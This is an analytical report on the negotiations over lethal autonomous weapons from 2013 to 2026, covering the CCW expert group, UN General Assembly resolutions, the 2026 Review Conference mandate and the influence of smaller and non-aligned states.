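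### From the first expert meeting to the failed mandate of 2021

In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to convene experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which every party can attend, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

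Supporters of a treaty hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would authorise negotiations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. The campaign was not neutral, but the official decision, reprinted by the United Nations (2022), shows that the majority obtained little. The expert group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the parties did not commit to any agreement.

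In 2023, 14 smaller states wrote the treaty they wanted and submitted it to the CCW as a draft Protocol VI, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Nine of the 14, including Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). Pakistan and Palestine also submitted their own proposals. The parties did not adopt any of these texts, but from then on the group had complete drafts to discuss.

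### Pressure from the General Assembly

Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table gives each resolution's votes for, votes against and abstentions in both the First Committee and the full Assembly, because attendance differs between the two.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main purpose of the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Ask the Secretary-General to report on states' views |
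| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Open informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Urge CCW parties to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation" |

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution, with 163 votes in favour.

Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. In 2023 it argued that the Assembly's text would undermine the CCW expert group's work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted with Russia in the committee, while China and seven others abstained. The United States voted for that resolution but against the one in 2025. By then the Assembly was asking for a step towards negotiations, but the United States also had a new administration, so the stronger wording may not be the only reason its vote changed.

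Smaller states control the agenda on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. Twenty-one countries sponsored the Assembly's 2025 draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). None is a great power, and Kiribati, San Marino and Tonga are among the smallest states in the world. Although the sponsors had a majority in 2024, they accepted a weaker text to keep the support of more countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that they left a treaty mandate out of that year's resolution because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed it.

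The 2024 resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Ninety-six countries attended, including some that do not belong to the CCW. They could discuss human rights, ethics and the spread of weapons to armed groups, subjects that receive less attention in Geneva, but could not take decisions.

It is plausible that the Assembly influenced the CCW, but hard to prove. In November 2023, about two weeks after the First Committee's first vote, the CCW parties gave their expert group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without prejudging the kind of instrument. Russia and India, which had voted against the resolution, could have blocked this mandate but did not. Both say that the CCW is the right place for the talks, and if it had produced nothing, other states would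 have had a reason to move the talks elsewhere.

### How a majority formed inside the CCW

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. He combined the delegations' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as they debated it.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement by 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Brazil had drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, according to the United Nations (2025). Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists both NATO members, including France and Germany, and states outside the alliance, such as Pakistan, Lesotho and Sierra Leone. Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, which are not parties to the CCW, joined as observers. The official version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted two months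 later has 44 names. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer on the list.

By August 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). At the expert group's last session, a few weeks later, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the CCW's African parties. Human Rights Watch then counted 76 supporters, 70 of them parties. For the first time, a majority of the CCW's members had asked for negotiations. This majority had no formal power under the consensus rule, but it made the opponents easier to identify and their position harder to describe as the general view.

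### What the 2026 elements would prohibit and regulate

The expert group adopted its non-binding elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch and national delegates described the elements at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

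The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

The prohibition covers systems that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. Suppose a drone attacks any large vehicle it detects and cannot tell a tank from a bus. Existing law already forbids an army from using it in a town, so the prohibition adds little.

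The rules for other autonomous weapons go somewhat further. An army must keep enough control and human judgment to comply with the law, although it may exercise them indirectly. For example, a commander might choose where and when a drone can search for radar stations but not approve each attack. People must also be able to understand how the weapon is likely to behave and what its effects will be. States should take measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life, and people remain accountable for its use.

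#### What Russia and the United States had removed

Supporters of a treaty lost much of the text in the final days. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. The final version no longer mentions:

- the design and development of autonomous weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law, such as human rights law;
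- ethical considerations;
- the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Norway also regretted the loss of a rule requiring a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland had wanted legal reviews of weapons that are modified after their first approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the absence of prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour is unpredictable.

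The loss of traceability could matter most in practice. A traceable weapon leaves records of what it detected and who gave it which instructions, and those records could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

#### Which passages came from smaller states

Few sentences in the elements have a single author, because the chair merged proposals from many delegations, but the passage on bias is easier to trace than most. Software may misidentify some groups of people more often than others if its developers trained it on too few examples of them. In 2024 Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama submitted a working paper on this problem (in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The final elements mention the need to reduce bias. Two of the six countries belong to NATO, so smaller states share the credit even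 for this passage.

Smaller states won part of what they wanted on human control. Austria, Brazil and Ireland, along with Australia, Germany, Britain and others, supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia thought it subjective, and the United States denied that existing law required it. The group settled on "control and human judgment", which keeps the idea but is vaguer about how much control is enough.

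They had less success in removing the word "lethal". Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and others wanted to drop it, partly because the laws of war do not distinguish weapons by whether they kill. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* names China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the countries that wanted to keep it. The final report still refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons.

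A government may think it has accepted very little. At the close of the September session, Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript. It also rejected the elements as a basis for a binding agreement. Brazil and Mexico considered the same text a sufficient starting point for a treaty, despite its gaps.

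### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. According to Kommersant, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol and adopt it within a year.

Only one of the seven, Panama, belongs to NAM. Brazil and Mexico are observers of the Movement, Austria and Ireland are neutral, and Belgium is in NATO. New Zealand is a close American partner, although the United States suspended its defence obligations to it in 1986 in a dispute over nuclear ships. The seven had experience in common. Every member except Panama had belonged to the core group behind at least one of the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and Austria, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to all three.

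#### A dispute over who could be in the room

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It objected to the participation of the European Union and campaign groups, among others. The delegates continued in informal session. Russia had forced the parties' annual meeting into the same format for the same reason in November 2024, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*.

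The dispute also hurt smaller states that had never joined the convention. Egypt signed the CCW in 1981 but has not ratified it. On the last day, its delegation shouted at the conference president, Julian Thöni of Switzerland, to protest the exclusion of non-member states from the negotiations. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* retells this from The Guardian's account.

Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on the Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. It also reports that the United States proposed stretching any negotiations over five years, while France sought support for an agreement with both binding and voluntary parts.

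Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed a commitment to binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Israel had argued in September that the elements did not prejudge what kind of agreement should follow and that the CCW should continue its discussions. China expressed support for a protocol, or at least openness to one, but it has long defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly.

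#### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the mandate's failure to specify a convention, because an "instrument" can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. When the General Assembly set up a committee on cybercrime in 2019, at Russia's initiative, it asked the committee to "elaborate" a convention. The committee therefore knew from the beginning what it was writing, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024.

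Compared with the two earlier mandates, the new one is still a step forward.

| Decision | Task of the expert group | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Elaborate "possible measures" | Not specified |
| 2023 | Formulate "elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Left open, but the group is to make recommendations |

The group has two years, 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that it has to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni expects the group to clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The group must work by consensus, and the parties have not promised to adopt anything in 2028.

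Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the seven sponsors secured work on an actual agreement, with a deadline, but no assurance about what the agreement would require. Nakamitsu also regretted that quarrels over procedure had kept the parties from reviewing how well they were following the convention's existing rules.

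### How many countries want a treaty?

Reports on the talks give very different figures for the number of supporters, because they measure different things.

Seventy-six governments have said they are ready to move to negotiations. Not all of them insist on a binding result. France signed the 2025 joint statement and told the other parties in September 2026 that it could accept a negotiating mandate, but it prefers a partly voluntary agreement.

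Around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Oddly, more countries support the more ambitious goal, probably because a government can call for a treaty in a speech without joining a statement about the CCW's text, and some governments may prefer another forum. Reuters does not list the countries, so this explanation cannot be checked.

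The 163 votes in the First Committee are the broadest but weakest measure of support. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Voting for it did not commit a government to sign a treaty or even to support one in Geneva. The vote was open to all UN members, including many outside the CCW.

None of these majorities is decisive under the CCW's rules. Even if the convention decided by a two-thirds vote, the 70 parties that have declared support would fall short of the 86 needed if all 128 parties voted. Two thirds of the General Assembly's 193 members is 129, well below 163.

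### The case against a new treaty

Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, whatever weapon an army uses. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is possible because a machine does not panic and might identify some targets more accurately than a frightened soldier.

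Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules do not answer the practical questions. Austria fears that each government will interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC similarly complains that the 2026 elements mostly restate general principles and give little operational guidance to people who build or use the weapons. Türkiye and Brazil disagree over whether "control" in the same text creates any new duty, which supports the case for a treaty because it suggests that existing law is probably too vague on this point, even if its basic principles are sound.

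The United States has stressed that much technical work remains. At the September meeting it asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. A rule that misdescribes the technology could ban useful defences, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, or fail to cover the next generation of weapons. But the parties have been discussing these questions since 2014, and armies are not waiting for them to finish. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, so more time might not change their positions.

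Singapore, a non-aligned state, argued in September that a premature treaty could hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This objection is stronger than the claim that existing law is enough, because the bans on mines and cluster munitions restrained their members much more than outsiders. A treaty could still restrain the exporters and smaller armies that joined it.

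### Where could states negotiate next?

Staying in the CCW keeps the main military powers in the talks. In 1995 the convention's parties agreed to a similar ban, on lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, China and Russia all accepted it, but few armies thought they needed blinding lasers. The parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

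Article 8 of the CCW also provides a procedure that does not require consensus at the start. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to which all states, including Egypt, are invited. Panama mentioned Article 8 in September as an option worth exploring. The 70 parties that support negotiations are a majority of the 128, so they could call such a conference if they stayed united. Adopting a protocol would be harder, because the conference would have to do so in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus.

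The General Assembly could open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it at a conference that needed consensus. Stop Killer Robots favours the Assembly because every state can take part and no state can abuse a veto. Talks there could also cover the use of autonomous weapons by police and border guards, which the CCW, a convention on armed conflict, does not address.

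A resolution that took the negotiations away from Geneva might not win the same 163 votes. The Assembly's resolutions have so far encouraged the CCW to do the work, and some supporters of a treaty want the work to stay there. They include South Africa, which warned in September against splitting the talks among several forums.

An independent process, like the ones that banned mines and cluster munitions, would be the fastest route to a strong text. Its organisers could limit participation to governments that accepted the goal. They would need a country willing to host and pay for the talks, and fewer arms producers would probably attend than would join talks in the Assembly. The seven sponsors of the November proposal have enough experience to organise such a process, but they have far less influence over arms producers than the CCW does.

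Supporters can work on the text in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a resolution for the General Assembly in case the group fails. A credible plan to leave would give them a better alternative to a deal in Geneva and might persuade some opponents to compromise. Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive, which suggests it would rather keep the issue in Geneva, where it has a veto. The threat of leaving would put less pressure on a government that expects to ignore any treaty written elsewhere.

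With each year of waiting, more armies also buy autonomous weapons, train with them and come to depend on them, so a country that would give up little under a ban in 2026 could have to give up much more by 2028. On the other hand, negotiators in any forum can use the elements adopted in September. Russia, the United States and Israel all accepted those elements, so they would find it hard to dismiss the same passages as extreme in a treaty drafted without their participation.

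## Why do non-aligned countries not act as one in these talks?

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2017, but its members seldom work together to get one. Many have nobody free to follow the talks. Others follow them closely but have rivals, arms industries or foreign backers that give them reasons to disagree. More money for diplomacy would ease the staff shortage but do little to resolve these disagreements.

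### One diplomat for all of disarmament

For *Strained missions*, a study of the staffing problem, Bhila (2024) interviewed ten diplomats between May and December 2023. Each was the only disarmament diplomat in Geneva for a small state in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. Bhila also observed sessions of the expert group on autonomous weapons from 2022 and reviewed recordings going back to 2017.

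For each session, a diplomat has to read the draft report and other countries' papers, write statements and respond to new proposals, sometimes during another meeting elsewhere. One interviewee said a delegate from an arms-producing country had asked them which paragraph of the report they were in charge of. The delegate had assumed that every country divided the text among several specialists, but the interviewee had to read all of it.

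These diplomats get little help from home. Most of their governments have no policy on military AI, so the diplomats have to learn the subject themselves, persuade a ministry that it matters and get approval for each position. An African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament talks got a strong warning from the capital for introducing ideas nobody there had discussed. One interviewee said their country concentrated on nuclear disarmament and that even thinking about autonomous weapons was "far-fetched". In three interviews, diplomats said "bread and butter" issues came first.

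Larger countries also put pressure on non-aligned states. Some interviewees told Bhila that small developing states avoid raising certain points about autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade and development. At one session, a diplomat said their delegation was waiting to see what its partners thought. Bhila took "partners" to mean China and Russia.

Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common such bargains are. Bhila also founded an organisation that belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so he is not a neutral observer. But the staffing problem fits Panke's larger studies of international negotiations, which found that countries with weaker government administrations speak less.

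Far more countries vote on autonomous weapons in New York than speak about them in Geneva, partly because voting for a resolution takes little preparation. The expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so a delegation that wants to influence the result has to argue about legal and technical wording for days.

Long sessions add to the difficulty. Bhila told RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law, that heavily armed states often make talks run late into the night because small delegations cannot send in a fresh team. In May 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states wanted the group's report to mention race, ethnicity, gender and age. The first draft included some of this, but the final draft, written long after working hours, left it all out. It is hard to prove that anyone planned the delay, but late finishes are common, and delegates also reached both main agreements of 2026 in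 the middle of the night.

In September 2026, the United States proposed extra sessions and subgroups, which could make the imbalance worse because a country with one diplomat could not attend two subgroups at once. Panama, by contrast, said that the group should meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat its old discussions, because Geneva's disarmament calendar was already so full, according to a United Nations transcript.

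### Who takes part

The number of Global South countries making formal contributions to the talks doubled between 2014 and 2018, according to *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019). From 2014 to early 2019, 39 of the convention's 72 Global South parties (54 percent) contributed at least once, compared with 35 of the other 53 parties (66 percent).

African countries took part much less. Bhila told RSIL that only 17 of the continent's 54 states had contributed between 2017, when the expert group began work, and mid-2023. Some could not afford to attend, and about half had neither signed nor joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Strained missions*, he counted 63 Global South states outside the convention, while every Western state except Andorra belonged to it.

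Even committed supporters of a treaty miss meetings. The United Nations (2025) list of parties at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 includes Sierra Leone, Togo and Uganda, but not Liberia, Madagascar, Senegal or Zambia. Lesotho is also missing, although it had joined Brazil's call for negotiations two months earlier. El Salvador, Guatemala and Uruguay are missing too, although they belong to the group that wrote the 2023 draft treaty.

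#### The "militarily significant states"

Small delegations that do attend may find that others give their views less weight. In March 2019, as support for a ban was growing, Finland stressed that it was important for the "militarily significant states" to take part. Finland, which was not yet in NATO, took the phrase from the convention's preamble. Acheson (2019), in *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up*, objected that this gave the best-armed countries a greater say over everyone's security. "Insignificant states" was Acheson's own ironic name for the rest, not a delegate's, and the article appeared in a newsletter that campaigns for disarmament.

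The preamble only partly supports Finland's position. It says that all states should join the convention, especially militarily significant ones, but it does not give militarily significant states more say once they join. Finland's practical point is stronger, because a treaty without the main military powers would not limit their weapons.

### What the Movement wants, and which members disagree

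In November 2017 NAM urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, and it repeated its concerns in two statements in 2018. In April 2018 the African Group went further and called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. A 2022 NAM paper submitted by Venezuela again called for a legally binding instrument and referred to morality and ethics.

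The Movement has had trouble turning this position into a negotiating strategy. Bhila was told that the country in the chair usually reuses an earlier statement with a few changes. One diplomat from a NAM country said autonomous weapons were "very far from our common interest", and another interviewee said the members had no common position on disarmament. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that NAM had not been very active in the expert group because its members disagreed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), Uganda still spoke for the Movement at that annual meeting, but Cuba, Pakistan, Singapore and others also spoke for themselves.

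In 2026 it was NAM's turn to nominate the president of the Seventh Review Conference, but it put nobody forward, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Uganda's delegate announced this without giving a reason. The group of Western states then nominated Julien Thöni of Switzerland. Switzerland also wanted a binding treaty, so the change probably did not hurt supporters of one, but NAM lost a post whose holder can shape what delegates discuss and when.

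Members have also voted against the Movement's position. In 2023, India, Mali, Niger and Belarus opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Mali has no significant arms industry to protect, and its military government was relying on Russian mercenaries at the time, so its vote probably had more to do with its relations with Moscow than with autonomous weapons.

### How rivals and arms industries divide the members

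Hoppenbrouwers found that small Global South states tend to want a strict treaty, while the largest powers resist one and middle powers' positions vary. He argued that a country's security situation explains its position better than its membership of the Global South. Middle powers far from likely battlefields, such as Brazil and Mexico, joined the smaller states in criticising the weapons, while those closer to conflicts were more interested in acquiring them. His comparison also includes countries that are not non-aligned, such as China and NATO member Turkey, but the positions of individual NAM members mostly fit this pattern.

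#### India and Pakistan

India already uses AI to direct swarms of drones and support its intelligence work, and has said that existing law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. India and Pakistan both used large numbers of drones when they fought for four days in May 2025. At the September 2026 meeting, India said that countries live in "different security realities" and asked for more time to deliberate rather than a mandate to negotiate. It also warned against stigmatising new technology.

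India has nevertheless softened its opposition, voting against the 2023 resolution but for the one in 2025. India (2025) acknowledged that the sponsors had tried to accommodate its concerns, but repeated that the CCW was the right place for the talks and abstained on a paragraph about human rights law. Explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI, India said it did not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflicts. Its support for the 2025 resolution therefore showed that it now found the text acceptable, but not that it now supported a treaty.

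Pakistan supports legal limits, and was the first Global South state to make statements in the talks. Bode attributes this partly to the history of drone strikes on its territory, mostly by the United States. Pakistan also insists that a treaty address escalation between rivals as well as harm to civilians. Meanwhile, it is funding its own military AI. Hoppenbrouwers concludes that without a treaty, Pakistan would rather match India than fall behind.

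Pakistan has refused to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear bomb material. That ban would have preserved India's larger stockpile, whereas a limit on autonomous weapons could stop India from building up a new advantage. In both cases Pakistan has judged a treaty by its effect on the balance with India.

The rivalry between India and Pakistan also affects less ambitious proposals. In November 2026, India and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional arms control, which 180 countries supported, according to Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?*. India's delegate argued that its security concerns extended beyond the region. NAM would have difficulty agreeing on detailed weapons rules when India and Pakistan, two of its most heavily armed members, disagree about which threats to count.

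#### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil and South Africa both want negotiations, though both have substantial arms industries. Neither faces a neighbour likely to attack it. This suggests that a nearby enemy affects a country's position more than an arms industry does, although two countries are too few to be sure.

Brazil, which is only an observer of NAM, has changed its approach. It once favoured measures that a diplomat interviewed by Bhila described as "very far from the aspiration of an actual protocol". The diplomat wondered whether Brazil, Mexico and Chile were developing or using defensive autonomous weapons. By 2025 Brazil was leading the call to negotiate a text, and in November 2026 it and six other countries proposed a new protocol. When that proposal failed, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA's *Nations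 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

South Africa asked in September 2026 for a clear mandate to negotiate. It also wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where countries with different security interests and technical abilities meet. Bhila named South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt as among the few African states that might want to develop autonomous weapons. If South Africa does want to, it would have a reason to prefer a forum where it can help write the exceptions as well as the bans.

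#### Egypt, Iran and Sri Lanka

Egypt has a large army and borders Libya, Sudan and Gaza, which have all seen recent wars, but it voted for the 2023 resolution. Its delegate said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill and that people must remain accountable for lethal force, according to the United Nations. Egypt's vote is some evidence against the theory that countries near conflicts resist restrictions. However, the resolution only asked for a report, so voting for it placed no limits on Egypt, which has never ratified the CCW.

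Iran abstained on that resolution and again in 2025 on a resolution about military AI. It makes and exports large numbers of attack drones, which are a cheap way to threaten countries with much stronger air forces. AI-assisted targeting has also been used against Iran, so it has reasons both to want limits and to avoid them. Abstaining left it free to argue either way. Iran is not a party to the CCW, so it has no veto there.

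Sri Lanka has no arms industry comparable to India's and little military influence abroad. In September 2026 it asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate outside human control or target people directly, and said the need for consensus should not block progress. India, which has many more military options to protect, said the parties should decide by consensus on the future of the group holding the talks.

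Hoppenbrouwers predicted in 2024 that more Global South states might accept autonomous weapons as their rivals acquired them. So far, official positions have moved the other way. Support for negotiations has grown, and India has stopped voting against the Assembly's resolutions. But a government can call for a treaty while buying the weapons, as Pakistan does, so a government's purchases may be better evidence than its speeches of what it would give up.

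### Smaller groups with a shared aim

Countries that agreed on a treaty found it easier to work outside the large blocs. In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines started writing joint papers. They came from different regions, and the Philippines is an American ally, but their diplomats knew the subject and wanted the same result. Palestine, Sierra Leone, Nigeria and others joined later, and by 2024 the group had 15 members.

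Sharing the work partly made up for the delegations' small size. The group argued in its papers that human control over force was valuable in itself, not only as a way to comply with the laws of war. After the group submitted a complete draft treaty, the United States and other powers presented their own ideas as draft articles. One diplomat saw this as "the American way of extending their hand". The diplomat was an interested party, and the American articles were not an offer to negotiate a treaty, but they let delegations compare the two sides' proposals line by line.

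Expertise can matter more than numbers in such exchanges. An interviewee described a single Palestinian delegate who wrote a detailed working paper and debated with the American delegation, which also met her privately. But not every small state has such a diplomat, and a successor may have to start again.

A group formed around a single issue can also include countries with different interests. Stop Killer Robots noted that Brazil's 2025 statement had support both from states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and from states that the weapons could harm most. Such a group can agree on a position more easily than NAM because countries that disagree stay out, but this also means it cannot speak for all non-aligned countries.

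### Did regional declarations hold?

Governments also tried to build support region by region. At a conference hosted by Costa Rica in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states agreed on the Belén communiqué, in which they called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community, a bloc of mostly small island states, issued its own declaration that September, and West African governments followed with the Freetown communiqué in April 2024. All three groups committed to work towards new international law on autonomous weapons.

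The hosts of the regional meetings kept to their positions. Costa Rica stayed active in the talks, and Sierra Leone, where the West African governments met, joined Brazil's 2025 statement. Nigeria joined it two months later. But all three had supported a treaty before their regional meetings, so the declarations were not the reason for their support. The Belén meeting may have influenced Brazil, which took the lead only afterward, although its government had also changed in January 2023.

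The Freetown communiqué did not bring in the region's main dissenters. Mali and Niger had announced in January 2024, three months before the conference, that they were leaving the West African bloc. The Caribbean declaration did little to increase attendance in Geneva. Many members of the Caribbean bloc have never joined the CCW. Jamaica and Grenada have joined, but neither is on the attendance list for November 2025. One of Bhila's interviewees said a country like Barbados would engage strongly on climate change and leave other subjects alone.

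Hoppenbrouwers expects regional declarations to make it harder for a government to change its mind. Argentina shows how weak that restraint can be. It was an early member of the group that Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines founded, but in late 2023 it elected a president much closer to Washington. Two years later it voted alongside the United States and Russia against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. That resolution dealt with a different subject, but Argentina had clearly moved away from its former partners on military AI.

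A binding regional treaty would restrain governments more. Hoppenbrouwers suggests zones free of autonomous weapons, inspired by the existing nuclear-weapon-free zones. States could start such a zone without the great powers' permission, but it would be harder to police than a nuclear one because an ordinary drone may become autonomous with new software.

### Who pays for help, and does it shape positions?

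Since 2006, donors to the CCW's sponsorship programme have paid for delegates from poorer countries to travel to meetings. Travel was one of the costs that Bhila's interviewees described. One said that many capitals were 12 or 14 hours from Geneva by plane, so a government could not easily send even one expert. But the sponsorship covers only a week in Geneva, and delegates also need months of reading beforehand and someone at home who can answer questions. Donors also choose how much to give, so the poorest delegations cannot count on the money.

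Campaign groups provide some of the missing expertise by writing briefings, analysing drafts and suggesting language that diplomats can use. Many Global South states adopted the idea of "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 had introduced, and several thanked campaigners in their statements.

Bode reports that the military ethicist Jai Galliott attributed these states' cooperation with campaigners partly to a lack of information. If so, campaigners were leading governments that could not judge the arguments for themselves. Bode rejects this as condescending. Canada and Norway also worked closely with campaigners on mines and cluster munitions, and scholars generally treated that as leadership.

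Bode is right that the same conduct deserves the same description, but the concern about outside advice remains. A diplomat with no advisers at home is more likely to depend on whoever offers help, which could equally be a great power's lawyers. Outside advice is most likely to have replaced a country's own judgment if its delegates repeat the adviser's position even where the country's interests differ from the adviser's.

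Supporters of a treaty do not all share the Stop Killer Robots campaign's view on where to negotiate it. The campaign prefers the General Assembly, while South Africa, which also wants a treaty, would keep the talks in the CCW.

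## What say do smaller states have in wider talks on AI?

Governments also discuss AI-assisted targeting, AI in nuclear command and the risks of frontier models, but none of these talks yet has a mandate to draft a treaty. They produce declarations, reports and resolutions instead. Smaller states can join most of the talks and have led several. The United States supported many of these efforts until 2024 but now rejects most of them.

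### The summits on military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover more than autonomous weapons and include targeting software such as Maven. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the organisers invited every country except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

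| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of 85 countries present | No | No |

None of these documents is binding. The 2026 text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Governments also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

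In a Reuters report published by Asia Financial, delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Both the tension and the policies changed between 2024 and 2026, so it is hard to tell which kept more countries from signing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

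Allied middle powers set most of the agenda. Non-aligned states have done more to organise the summits than to start them. Kenya and Singapore were among the co-hosts of the Seoul summit, and the organisers held regional consultations beforehand in cities including Nairobi and Santiago. Kenya will host the fourth summit in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the summit could give countries of the Global South better access to the companies that develop AI, which diplomats rarely get in Geneva.

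### Military AI at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The First Committee approved the first in 2024 by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the full Assembly adopted the second resolution by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against.

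The 2025 resolution provided for a three-day meeting of states in Geneva. The United States objected that the meeting could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. States would only exchange views, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would write a factual summary.

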